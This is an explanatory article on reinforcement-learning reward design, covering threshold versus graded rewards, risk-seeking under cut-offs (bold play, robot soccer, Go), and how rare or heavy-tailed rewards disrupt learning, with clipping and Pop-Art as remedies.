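The rewards for approaching the handle add up to at most 0.6 per step. At a weight of 2.0 without a band, changing one control by 0.1 is penalised by 0.2, a third of that maximum. Hovering two metres from the handle already earns about 0.11, so a drone that hardly moves can get more reward than a beginner that tries to reach the handle. With the band, the same change brings no penalty. The band mainly makes the choice of weight less critical. It isn't clear that the band is better than a well-chosen small weight, since the drone also learned the task with a weight of 0.02 and no band.

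The drone has to make small changes in its actions to fly, so those changes are neither noise nor gaming. The band works because the designers don't care whether a smooth flight becomes even smoother. This suggests a better rule, which is to make the reward flat where differences don't matter to the designer and sloped where they do. By this rule, the reward for the boxes should be graded across the whole range, and the reward for the accelerator should stop increasing at the target.

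An agent will use the full range that a band allows. Jin and colleagues also penalised speeds above 0.8 metres per second, and the drone averaged 0.803 on a real flight, compared with 1.097 without the penalty. A designer who prefers 0.5 therefore can't rely on a limit of 0.8 to produce it.

### Designs between the two

Designers can choose how much weight each cut-off gets. Let g(r) be the reward for an outcome with measured quality r, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g rises smoothly, the identity for graded rewards becomes

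E[g(r)] = g(0) + ∫₀¹ g′(τ) P(r > τ) dτ

The weight on a cut-off τ is the slope of the reward there, g′(τ). If the reward jumps at τ, the weight is the size of the jump. The next table shows these weights for several designs centred on a quality of 0.7, each scaled so that its weights add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Reward | Cut-offs below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded throughout | 60% | 20% | 20% |
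| Single cut-off at 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Equal steps at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| S-shaped curve | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| Zero below 0.7, graded above | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Graded up to 0.7, flat above | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Tiered | 26% | 48% | 27% |

The fifth row has the shape of Dong's match score, and the sixth is a tolerance band written as a reward.

A reward with several steps gives an agent intermediate targets, like the bands in the accelerator's reward. If the steps are narrower than the scatter in the agent's results, it will regularly land on different steps and can learn from them almost as it would from a graded reward. If they are much wider, it can get stuck in the middle of a step, where small improvements don't change the reward.

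The S-shaped curve in the table is

g(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−20(r − 0.7)))

The smooth curve has a slope of 5 at a quality of 0.7, five times that of the graded reward. At 0.3 its slope is only about 0.007, roughly 1/150 of the graded reward's. Such a curve technically rewards every improvement, but a beginner far below the middle gets little extra reward for improving.

Smoothing also makes little difference if the agent's scores already vary widely. When scores vary around the cut-off, the agent succeeds more often as its average rises, so its success rate already follows an S-shaped curve. Replacing the hard cut-off with the curve above widens the region with a useful signal by only about a third if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, but makes it more than four times as wide if the standard deviation is 0.02.

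A tiered reward sorts outcomes into classes and grades them within each class. In the table, failures earn between 0 and 0.3 depending on how close they came, while successes earn between 0.6 and 1.0 depending on how good they were. The jump from 0.3 to 0.6 puts extra weight on succeeding. For a model that clicks on items on a screen, Ramasubramanian and colleagues use a similar reward that combines a graded score for distance with a bonus for clicking inside the target.

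Every success now earns more than any failure, but a policy that sometimes succeeds can still earn less than one that never does, because the agent maximises its average reward. A policy that always just misses earns about 0.3. If another policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, always at the lowest successful level, and fails badly in the rest, it earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Under the tiered reward, the agent would therefore learn to favour the policy that never succeeds. To reverse this, the designer would have to keep the credit for a near miss below 0.24, and lower still if the agent's first successes are rarer.

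Ramasubramanian and colleagues' maze task shows that partial credit may not be enough for a weak starting model. Failed attempts earned credit for ending closer to the exit, and successful ones earned more for shorter paths. GRPO and RLOO worked well when the starting model already found a shortest path fairly often, but they were unreliable with the weakest starting models, which found a shortest path in as few as 0.01% of attempts.

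## Why do agents take more risk below a threshold and less above it?

Under a threshold reward, an agent earns no more for a near miss than for a complete failure, so an agent that is likely to fail has nothing to lose by taking risks. Once an agent is likely to pass, it does best to avoid risk, because a result far above the threshold earns nothing extra.

### Average and spread

Suppose again that an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its chance of passing a cut-off τ is

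P(score > τ) = Φ((μ − τ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table compares an agent whose average is 10 points below the cut-off with one whose average is 10 points above it.

| Standard deviation | Average 10 below | Average 10 above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% |

More spread moves the chance of passing towards 50%, which helps the first agent and hurts the second.

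Either agent will also accept a lower average to get the spread it needs. If the first agent can double its standard deviation from 5 to 10, it is more likely to finish above the threshold as long as its average falls by less than another 10 points. If the second agent can halve its standard deviation from 10 to 5, it can lose almost 5 points of its average and still be more likely to finish above the threshold.

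Adding one point to the spread σ changes the chance of passing (τ − μ)/σ times as much as adding one point to the average μ, where τ is the cut-off. For a weak agent whose average is two standard deviations below the cut-off, an extra point of spread therefore helps as much as two extra points of average. At the cut-off it has no effect, and two standard deviations above, it hurts as much as losing two points of average. A policy-gradient method that adjusts both numbers directly would start by raising the weak agent's spread twice as fast as its average.

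### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to reach a target fortune and doesn't care about anything else. Suppose she has half the target, and each bet doubles her stake with probability 0.45 and loses it otherwise. If she stakes everything, she succeeds 45% of the time. If she bets one-twentieth of the target each time, she has to get ten wins ahead before she falls ten behind, and her chance is

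1/(1 + (0.55/0.45)¹⁰) ≈ 12%

With favourable odds, small bets are better.

| Each bet, as a share of the target | Success with a 45% chance per bet | Success with a 55% chance per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 45% | 55% |
| 1/10 | 27% | 73% |
| 1/20 | 12% | 88% |
| 1/100 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

With a 45% chance of winning each bet, the gambler loses a tenth of her stake on average. She finishes with either nothing or the whole target, so her chance of reaching the target equals her average final fortune as a share of the target. That average fortune is her starting fortune minus a tenth of the average total she stakes. If she starts with half the target, staking it all at once reduces her chance from 50% to 45%. If she instead bets one-twentieth of the target at a time, she makes 76 bets on average, worth 3.8 times the target in total, which reduces her chance by 38 percentage points.

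Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, states Dubins and Savage's general result that if the chance of winning an even-money bet is below one half, no strategy beats always staking min(f, 1 − f), where f is the current fortune as a share of the target. Under this strategy, called bold play, the gambler stakes everything when she has less than half the target, and only what she needs to reach it when she has more. For example, with three-quarters of the target, she stakes the missing quarter and succeeds about 70% of the time.

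The theorem assumes that the odds are the same on every bet and that the gambler can stake any amount she has. Dubins later showed that bold play need not be best if the odds depend on her fortune. With a maximum stake, bold play is still optimal if the limit is 1/n of the target for a whole number n of at least 3, but Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that it can fail for some other limits. Schweinsberg proved that it fails for every irrational limit, because from some fortunes a slightly smaller first bet leaves the gambler better placed if she loses it.

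The theorem on bold play is less sensitive to time pressure. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) extends it to discounting and limited playing time. According to Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, bold play in even-money games also remains optimal when inflation keeps raising the target.

Both gamblers in the table start below the target, but only the one with bad odds should take large risks. This is because small bets tend to ruin a gambler at 45% but tend to carry her to the target at 55%. A deadline can make large risks right for the favoured gambler too. If she has half the target and one bet left, she has to stake everything to reach it.

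*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* shows the same pattern in games where two players gamble against each other. These games have an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player plays boldly and the favoured player plays timidly.

A learning agent usually doesn't know its odds at the start. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) gives strategies that are nearly optimal whatever the odds are, so in this simple game a player who doesn't know the odds can do almost as well as one who does.

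### Robot soccer

*Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) studies the same kind of objective in tasks with a time limit. In a thresholded-rewards problem, an agent collects ordinary rewards for a fixed number of steps. A threshold function then converts the total into the reward the agent tries to maximize. In soccer, the total is the goal difference, and the function gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

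Their example is a simplified match in which a team of robots chooses one of three plays at each step.

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | No goal | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 |

An agent that maximises its average goal difference will always choose the balanced play. To find the policy that gets the best results, McMillen and Veloso enlarge the state to include the number of steps left and the score so far, so that being level with ten steps left is a different state from being level with one left. They set all rewards to zero except the one after the last step, which turns the match into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

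They solve it backwards. With one step left, the three plays have these expected final rewards:

| Score | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behind | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The best entry in each row becomes the value of that state, and the calculation moves back one step. If the match is level with two steps left, the balanced play is worth 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 0.01. This is slightly better than a draw, because the team can defend a lead or attack to recover from a deficit.

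The solution is exact and visits each enlarged state only once, but the amount of computation still grows with the square of the match length and the square of the number of original states, so large problems need approximations.

In a 120-step match, a team that always plays balanced wins 44.2% of the time, loses 44.2% and draws the rest. With the optimal policy, it wins about 50% and loses 35%. The policy is to attack only when the team is behind and defend only when it is ahead. Early in the match, the team switches to attack or defense only if the gap is large, but smaller gaps are enough as time runs out.

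The optimal policy has a worse average goal difference than always playing balanced, since both of the other plays concede more than they score. The team still wins more matches because the extra goals it concedes tend to come in matches it was already losing.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random problems of this kind, in which the opponent was more likely to score than the team, whichever play the team chose. Policies that maximised the goal difference averaged a final reward of −0.066, while the optimal threshold policies averaged 0.197. McMillen and Veloso describe this as winning "with high probability" against superior opponents, but that is too strong for a gap of about 20 percentage points between wins and losses. The opponents also never changed their tactics. A real opponent could start defending too when it took the lead, which would probably remove some of the advantage.

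Most of the benefit of taking the threshold into account comes late in the match. In 60 of the random problems, ignoring the threshold for the first 40 of 120 steps reduced the average final reward only from 0.170 to 0.161.

### Agents that learn the policy

Those soccer policies came from known probabilities. In an earlier course project, *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, McMillen (2006) used a target to decide when a learning agent should explore. The agent had 1,000 steps in a corridor, with squares worth 0.5 per step near the start and a square worth 1 per step at the far end. It explored until its simulations suggested that its current policy would reach the target.

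With a target of 500, which requires finding the far square, 38% of runs succeeded. A standard method that explores at random, but less often over time, reached 500 in at most 11% of runs. But McMillen acknowledges that his agent has no reason to improve once its policy is good enough. With a target of 200, it might settle for alternating between a square worth 0.5 and one worth nothing, which earns about 250, even though staying on the 0.5 square would earn nearly 500.

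In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) trained agents to maximise the probability of reaching a destination before a deadline. Two hypothetical routes show what such an agent should learn. One takes 14 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and the other takes 15 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

| Minutes left | Faster, less predictable route | Slower, more predictable route |
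|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% on time | 50% on time |
| 16 | 84% | 84% |
| 18 | 97.7% | 99.9% |

Farhi found such a switch in a five-by-five grid of roads with random travel times. From the centre, the trained agent took a shorter route, which Farhi calls "potentially riskier", when it had less than about 17 time units left, and a longer, more reliable one when it had more.

The experiment is only a mild test of risk-taking, because travel time on each road had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 and an average between 1 and 5. Farhi also kept a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a route's value by 1% for every road on it. The agent therefore didn't exactly maximise the probability of arriving on time, and could prefer a route with fewer roads to a slightly more reliable one.

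Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) tested larger gambles in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their agent was given a running total of its rewards, and in one experiment it was scored only on how far its final total exceeded a target. The safe route through a small grid earned about 3.0. A riskier one averaged about 2.2 but earned about 4.5 one time in eight. The agent chose the riskier route in its most risk-seeking setting, with a target of 4 or more.

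If the first risky square gave no reward, the agent could no longer reach the target. All its actions were then equally worthless under its objective, so it moved at random, even though it could still earn some reward safely. A soccer team that is three goals behind with two steps left is in the same position. This kind of objective gives an agent no reason to limit its losses once it can no longer reach its target.

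A pass-or-fail objective can also cause problems when there is no deadline. In an example by Ávila Pires and colleagues, one action earns 1 and ends the task, while another earns nothing and lets the task continue. If any positive total is a pass, waiting one more step is as good as taking the reward now, as long as the agent takes it eventually. The planning methods they study can therefore produce a policy that waits forever.

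Even with the running total in the state, the objective can be hard to learn because the reward may arrive only at the end. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), which concerns a related risk-averse objective, notes that designers often resort to capping rewards or to special training schedules.

### Agents that cannot see the score

An agent can't follow the optimal soccer policy if it doesn't know the score. With one step left, the team should attack if it is one goal behind but not if it is one goal ahead, and an agent that can't see the score has to act the same way in both cases. A team that sees only the clock can do no better than play balanced throughout, because no style of play makes it more likely to score than to concede. Its expected final reward is 0 instead of 0.146. A team that sees the score but not the clock can't tell when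 a one-goal deficit means it should start attacking.

An agent whose actions depend on its running total of rewards still needs to receive rewards after training, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy. But Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that designers often measure rewards with equipment that is present only during training, such as motion-capture sensors.

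In one example, the agent has two objectives and its final score is the lower of the two totals. The first step adds 4 to one objective at random, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. If it saw the first result, it always scores 4. If it didn't, it picks the wrong objective half the time and scores 2 on average.

A model that predicts the missing reward doesn't help here, because its best prediction is the average, 2 for each objective. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe option that gives 3 on both objectives. An agent that won't be able to see its rewards should take this option, but it will learn to do so only if the designer also hides the true rewards from its policy during training. The same reasoning applies to a threshold on a single total. An agent doesn't need a separate running total if the rest of the state already determines it, as in some tasks without randomness.

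Training has to cover unusual scores as well. Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to start their agent with many different running totals. A soccer agent that started every match level and rarely fell three goals behind would get little practice at catching up.

### When the gamble is a mistake

A team that is behind in a knockout match is right to attack, because losing 5–0 eliminates it just as losing 1–0 does. The same behaviour is a distortion if the threshold is a proxy for a quantity that matters at every level.

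Suppose a water treatment plant rewards an agent for keeping a pollutant below 10 units, and harm is proportional to the amount of pollutant. On a bad day, the usual settings produce 12 units. A risky alternative produces 9 units half the time and 30 otherwise. The agent takes the gamble because it raises the chance of earning the reward from 0 to 50%, even though it also raises average pollution from 12 to 19.5 units.

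On a good day, the usual settings produce 9 units of pollution, and an alternative produces 2 units 95% of the time and 11 otherwise. The agent rejects the alternative because it might exceed the threshold, although it would reduce average pollution from 9 units to about 2.5. The threshold therefore makes the agent take too much risk on the bad day and too little on the good day.

As in the choice between a threshold and a graded reward, the deciding factor is whether the designer cares about differences on the same side of the cut-off, which can vary between uses of the same program. Many programs that play the board game Go learn only from wins and losses. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) lists drawbacks that include weaker moves when the program is ahead, narrow wins, and bad play in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. Narrow wins don't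 matter in a tournament, but weak moves are a problem for a player who wants to learn from the program.

Rewarding the margin alone would cause the opposite problem. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, an average margin of 0.4. Another wins by 60 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, an average of 1.5. An agent that maximises the average margin will choose the second move and usually lose.

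*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a smaller reward for the score margin that levels off when the margin is large. This gives KataGo an incentive to pick up likely extra points but little incentive to try for an unlikely large win.

*SAI* (2019) changes the objective during the game. When its program aimed for higher scores throughout, it gained points but won much less often. When it aimed for higher scores only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50% or 70%, it still gained points, and its win rate as black, normally 30.0%, never fell below 26.8%.

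## Why does a rare, large reward disrupt learning even when the objective is right?

The water treatment plant risked pollution because its reward function was flawed. An agent can also go wrong when its reward function matches the true objective exactly, because it has to learn what a rare reward is worth from very few examples.

A lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 on each step, and nothing otherwise, pays 1 per step on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The standard error of an average, which is its typical distance from the true mean, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. Estimating the lottery's mean to within 0.1 therefore takes about 100,000 steps. If each step paid 0 or 2 with equal probability, the mean would also be 1, but 100 steps would be enough.

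Smaller samples can make the estimate too low or too high. After 1,000 steps, about 37% of agents have never won and would estimate the lottery's value at 0, while another 26% have won at least twice and would estimate it at 2 or more.

### What one win does to a value estimate

Suppose the agent's estimate of the lottery's value is close to zero and its step size is 0.1. A win produces an error of about 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 100. Each losing step then lowers the estimate by 10%, so it falls below 1 after 44 steps. The next win comes about 1,000 steps later on average, and by then the estimate is usually close to zero again.

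The estimate averages 1 over the long run, so the update rule has no bias. But the agent over-weights a win just after it happens and under-weights it about 96% of the time. The estimate is within a factor of two of the correct value on only about 1.3% of steps.

When the rare event is a reward, the agent loses more by under-weighting it than by over-weighting it. Suppose the agent can choose on each step between the lottery and a sure payment of 0.5. It takes the option with the higher estimate, except on 10% of steps, when it picks at random. After a win, it plays the lottery for about 50 steps and then goes back to the sure payment. From then on it plays the lottery on only one step in 20, so the next win takes about 20,000 steps. Overall, it chooses the lottery, which is the better option, about 5% of the time. If the sure payment were 2, the lottery would be the worse option, but the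 agent would stop playing it about 40 steps after a win and lose only about 40 in reward.

The over-weighting lasts longer when the rare event is a penalty. After one collision, the warehouse cart avoided the short aisle for good. Even if it took that aisle at random on one trip in 20, it would need about 880 trips to bring the estimate back above zero.

A smaller step size reduces the swings, but it also slows down all other learning.

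| Step size | Rise after one win | Typical error of the estimate | Steps to remove 90% of an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 7.3 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.2 | 229 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.7 | 2,301 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 115,000 |

The agent could instead use a step size of 1/n for its nth sample, which reproduces the ordinary average. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give two standard conditions for estimates to converge to the true values. The step sizes must add up to infinity, and their squares must have a finite sum. The sequence 1/n meets both conditions, while a constant step size fails the second. However, the values that an agent estimates often change during training, partly because each estimate depends on other estimates. A constant step size lets the agent keep up with these changes, so designers can't simply make the step size shrink over time.

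### Lucky episodes in a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem. The basic rule multiplies the update for a whole episode by the episode's total reward, so a win reinforces every action in the episode, including actions that didn't contribute to it.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and on each one the agent goes left or right with equal probability. Going right earns 1 and going left earns nothing. The lottery also runs on every step, whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

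An ordinary episode earns about 10, and one with a win earns about 1,010. If the agent happens to go left 12 times in a winning episode, that single update lowers the probability of going right from 50% to about 12%, assuming a step size of 0.001 and one parameter for the choice between left and right. It would take about 570 updates from ordinary episodes to reverse this change, but a win occurs about once every 50 episodes.

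The updates still point in the correct direction on average. The typical error in the estimated direction shrinks to the size of the signal after about 22 episodes without the lottery, and after about 4,200 with it. Subtracting the average reward, which helped so much with easy thresholds, reduces the 4,200 only to about 4,000, because the error comes from the spread of the rewards, not their average level. Crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it roughly halves the number of episodes needed.

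If the rare reward does depend on the agent's choices, the agent may also stop producing it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues cite several studies in which standard training gradually made rare, high-reward attempts less likely. Between these attempts, updates raise the probability of more common ones, which lowers the probability of the rare ones because the probabilities must add up to 1. As the rare attempts become less frequent, the agent gets fewer chances to reverse the decline.

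### Spillover in a shared network

So far, the lottery has had its own value estimate. Most modern agents use one neural network for all their estimates, so changing its weights to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for other states.

Training usually minimises the squared error, which makes each correction proportional to the error. At the correct estimate of 1, a win has an error of 999 and each loss an error of −1. Over 1,000 steps with one win and 999 losses, the corrections cancel exactly. But networks usually learn from small batches, and a batch of 32 steps has a 97% chance of containing no win. If it contains one, the win's error of 999 far outweighs the losses' combined error of −31.

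Suppose the network's weights link the lottery to an unrelated state, so that raising the lottery's estimated value by 1 raises the other state's by 0.1. A win that adds 100 to the first estimate then adds 10 to the second. If the agent had correctly valued the second state at 2, it now values it at 12, although nothing has happened there. Temporal-difference learning can spread the error further, because it uses each state's estimate in the targets for the states that lead to it. Later visits correct these errors, but the estimates for rarely visited states can stay wrong for a long time.

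### When averages and confidence intervals fail

The lottery never pays more than 1,000, so its average eventually settles, but many guarantees for learning algorithms are weak for rewards like these. In *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that typical guarantees get worse as the range of possible rewards grows, even if that range is much larger than the standard deviation. For the lottery, a standard 95% confidence interval based only on the range needs about 46 million steps to narrow to ±0.2. An interval based on the standard deviation and a bell curve needs about 100,000.

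Heavy-tailed rewards are worse, because their extreme values are common enough that the variance may be infinite. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that requires only the average of |r|^α to be finite, where r is the reward and α is some number above 1 and at most 2. The variance is finite if α = 2, but may be infinite if α is lower, although the mean still exists. The paper gives network routing and asset prices as examples of where such rewards occur.

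Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x^α for every x above 1, with α = 1.5. The mean is 3, but the variance is infinite. The largest of 1,000 rewards is typically around 100, and the largest of a million is around 10,000. Reducing the error of an average tenfold takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite, about 1,000 times as much when α = 1.5, and 100 billion times as much when α = 1.1.

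Confidence intervals can fail even when the variance is finite. The next table shows how many standard errors an interval around an ordinary average must extend on each side.

| Required confidence | Bell-shaped rewards | Any rewards with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 3.3 | 32 |
| 99.9995% | 4.6 | 447 |

The last column comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) shows that for high confidence these widths can't shrink by more than a constant factor. Its worst case is also a lottery. A prize of 100,000 with a probability of one in 10 million has the same standard deviation as the original lottery. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of winning it is one in 1,000, and a single win moves the average by 10, or 32 standard errors.

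An agent with 10,000 estimates needs the bottom row's level of confidence in each one to be 95% sure that they are all within their intervals. *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) gives this reason for using high confidence levels, and finds that the ordinary average performs poorly at them.

### From careful exploration to random exploration

Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse how such rewards affect UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm. UCRL2 keeps confidence intervals for rewards and transitions, then follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable values in those intervals. A rarely tried action has a wide interval, so the agent has a reason to try it. As the agent tries the action, the interval narrows, and the agent can better distinguish good actions from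 bad ones.

The guarantee has to hold over more and more steps, so the permitted chance of error, δ, must keep shrinking. When rewards follow a bell curve, this barely widens the confidence interval, because its width depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ. For an ordinary average of heavy-tailed rewards, the width of a valid interval depends on a power of 1/δ, so shrinking δ widens the interval faster than new data can narrow it.

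In a simplified case, an agent chooses between two actions with average rewards of 1 and 0. Both have a standard deviation of 32, and δ is 1/t² after t steps. The agent always picks the action with the higher upper limit. With intervals for bell-shaped rewards, it picks the worse action about 36,000 times in a million steps. With intervals that are valid for any rewards with this standard deviation, each upper limit ends up about 45,000 above the action's average, so the difference of 1 between the averages hardly affects the choice. The agent picks each action about half the time, choosing the better one only about 22 more times over the million steps. Zhuang and Sui write that the algorithm "eventually devolves into random exploration".

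An agent can avoid this by keeping the narrow intervals, but those intervals are no longer valid, so the agent may stop exploring too early. Zhuang and Sui tested two learners designed for light-tailed rewards on two small tasks with heavy-tailed rewards. In 30 runs on each task, these learners earned more at first than methods built for heavy tails, but then settled on inferior policies and never identified the best one.

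Zhuang and Sui found that heavy-tailed reward noise also disrupted DQN, a method that estimates Q-values with a neural network. They trained it on MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and added symmetric heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. The noise didn't change which policy was best, but ordinary DQN got stuck in poor policies. This fits the spillover argument, although the experiment didn't separate spillover from the other effects of noise.

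All these tests used an extreme distribution, with α = 1.1. In MountainCar, the noise would exceed 1,000 in size about once every 570 steps, while an ordinary step gives a reward of −1. The results show that standard methods can fail under heavy tails, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in practice. Designers usually set a fixed reward for each event, so most event-based rewards resemble the bounded lottery more than this noise.

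Some of the difficulty would remain with any algorithm. Zhuang and Sui prove that, in the worst case, the total reward lost while learning grows at least as fast as T^(1/α) over T steps. Ignoring constants, this bound over a million steps is 10,000 at α = 1.5, compared with 1,000 when the variance is finite (α = 2). Clipping, normalisation and robust averages can still help, because ordinary averages often lose much more than this minimum.

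### Rare situations with ordinary rewards

An agent can also neglect a rare situation whose reward is no larger than the others'. *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) introduced three tests in which a few situations are very common and most are rare. The situations follow Zipfian distributions, where the probability of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k^a, with a between 1 and 3. In one test, the agent has to lift one of three objects on request. In another, a gridworld, it has to find a given object on one of 20 maps. The third, the labyrinth, mixes 30 tasks.

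In *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025), Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the gridworld test with ten maps. The table shows both studies' results for IMPALA, a widely used policy-gradient method. Labyrinth scores are percentages of human performance, and the others are success rates.

| Test | Same mix as in training | All situations equally often | Rarest situations |
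|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, Chan and colleagues | 97–100% | 65% | 59% |
| Gridworld, Chan and colleagues | 85% | 69% | 24% |
| Labyrinth, Chan and colleagues | 55% | 31% | 32% |
| Smaller gridworld, Fernandes and colleagues | 88% | 41% | 0% |

In the original gridworld, the four rarest objects on the four rarest maps make up about one episode in 18,000. An agent that failed every one of those episodes would lower its average success rate, the usual score, by less than 0.01 percentage points. The failure would be hard to notice in the score, and training gives the agent almost no incentive to learn these episodes. This neglect is nearly harmless unless the designer cares about them more than their frequency suggests, in which case the training objective is wrong.

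The labyrinth is weaker evidence than Chan and colleagues suggest for their claim that agents consistently do worse in rare situations. IMPALA scored about the same on the rarest labyrinth tasks as it did on average over all tasks. Chan and colleagues do caution against reading much into differences between methods, since each result comes from three runs.

The newer gridworld result is also less precise than it looks, because its "rarest" category contains only four cases (two objects on two maps). Fernandes and colleagues added a memory that retains rare experiences, which raised the score in this category from 0% to 25%, the equivalent of one case. Success over all situations rose from 41% to 66%, which is better evidence that the memory helped. They used a smaller version of the task because they couldn't reproduce the original results at full size.

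Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of this neglect. Chan and colleagues also trained a classifier, using correct answers instead of rewards, to tell whether a named object was on the left or the right. It scored 64% on rare objects, compared with 66% for a reinforcement learning agent on the equivalent task, and both scored 100% on the training mix. Robots that learn by imitation have similar trouble. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) finds that they tend to use the actions of common tasks when given a rare one, partly because they don't connect the instruction closely enough to what they see. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) attributes most failures on rare tasks to poor spatial reasoning.

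These learners had too few examples, and no large rewards to disrupt them. Raising the reward for a rare situation would give the agent more incentive to handle it well, but no more practice at it. If the situation occurs once in 1,000 episodes and success earns 1,000 times the usual reward, the agent would also be learning from a rare, large reward again, which would disrupt its learning.

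## Which methods make learning robust to rare, large rewards, and what do they change?

Most methods for steadying learning limit how much a single sample can change the agent. If the limit also lowers the average value of a rare reward, the agent may learn a different policy. A simple test is to offer the agent a choice between the lottery from the last section, which pays 1,000 with probability 0.001, and a sure payment of 1. Both pay 1 on average, so an agent that maximises average reward should be indifferent.

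| Method | Value of the lottery | Value of the sure payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping rewards to 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Square-root transform | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Median of block averages, 100 samples a block | usually 0 | 1 |
| Average of 25 evenly spaced quantiles | 0 | 1 |

The last four methods make the sure payment look far better because they shrink or discard the lottery's prize before averaging. This is partly why an agent that uses one of them learns smoothly.

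### Clipping in the Atari agents

DQN, known for learning many Atari video games with the same settings, clips every reward to between −1 and 1 because scores vary widely across these games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that most rewards in these games are either zero or outside that range. With clipping, the agent therefore maximises how often it gets a reward instead of how much it gets in total. If it can eat either three pellets worth 25 each or one ghost worth 1,600, clipping makes the pellets look three times as good. In the lottery, raising the prize to a million would not change the clipped reward.

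DQN also clipped temporal-difference errors to the same range, which alone would make its estimate of the lottery's value far too low. A win raises the estimate as if the error were 1, while each loss lowers it in proportion to the estimate. These updates balance on average when the estimate is about 0.001. With a limit of 10, they balance at about 0.01. The estimate is correct only if the limit is close to 1,000. A low limit slows learning about a reward that comes every time, but the final estimate is still correct.

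### Adaptive normalisation

Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the numbers that the network has to predict. Each prediction has the form

σ(w·h(x) + b) + μ

where h(x) is the output of the network's lower layers, w and b are the last layer's weights, and μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and spread. In value learning, a target Y is the reward plus the discounted next estimate. For each new target, the program does the following:

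1. It updates the running averages of the target and its square, μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY².
2. It calculates the new spread, σ = √(ν − μ²).
3. It multiplies w by σ_old/σ_new and replaces b with (σ_old·b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new, so that every prediction stays exactly the same.
4. It trains the network to predict the normalised target, (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose β is 0.01, the mean μ is 1 and the spread σ is 31.6 when the agent wins the lottery. The new mean is about 11 and the new spread about 104, so the network's target is 9.5 instead of 1,000. Without the third step, the network's estimate for a state it had valued at 5 would jump to 24.

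After normalisation, no target can exceed √((1 − β)/β), which is about 10 here and 100 for β = 0.0001. This limit holds for any reward distribution because the program updates the spread before it trains on the target.

Unlike clipping, Pop-Art doesn't lower the lottery's average value. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to ordinary training in which only the updates to the lower layers are divided by σ². The last layer still responds to the full error, so the lottery's estimated value jumps as much after a win as it would without Pop-Art. Pop-Art mainly keeps updates to the layers that all states share from growing with the square of the targets.

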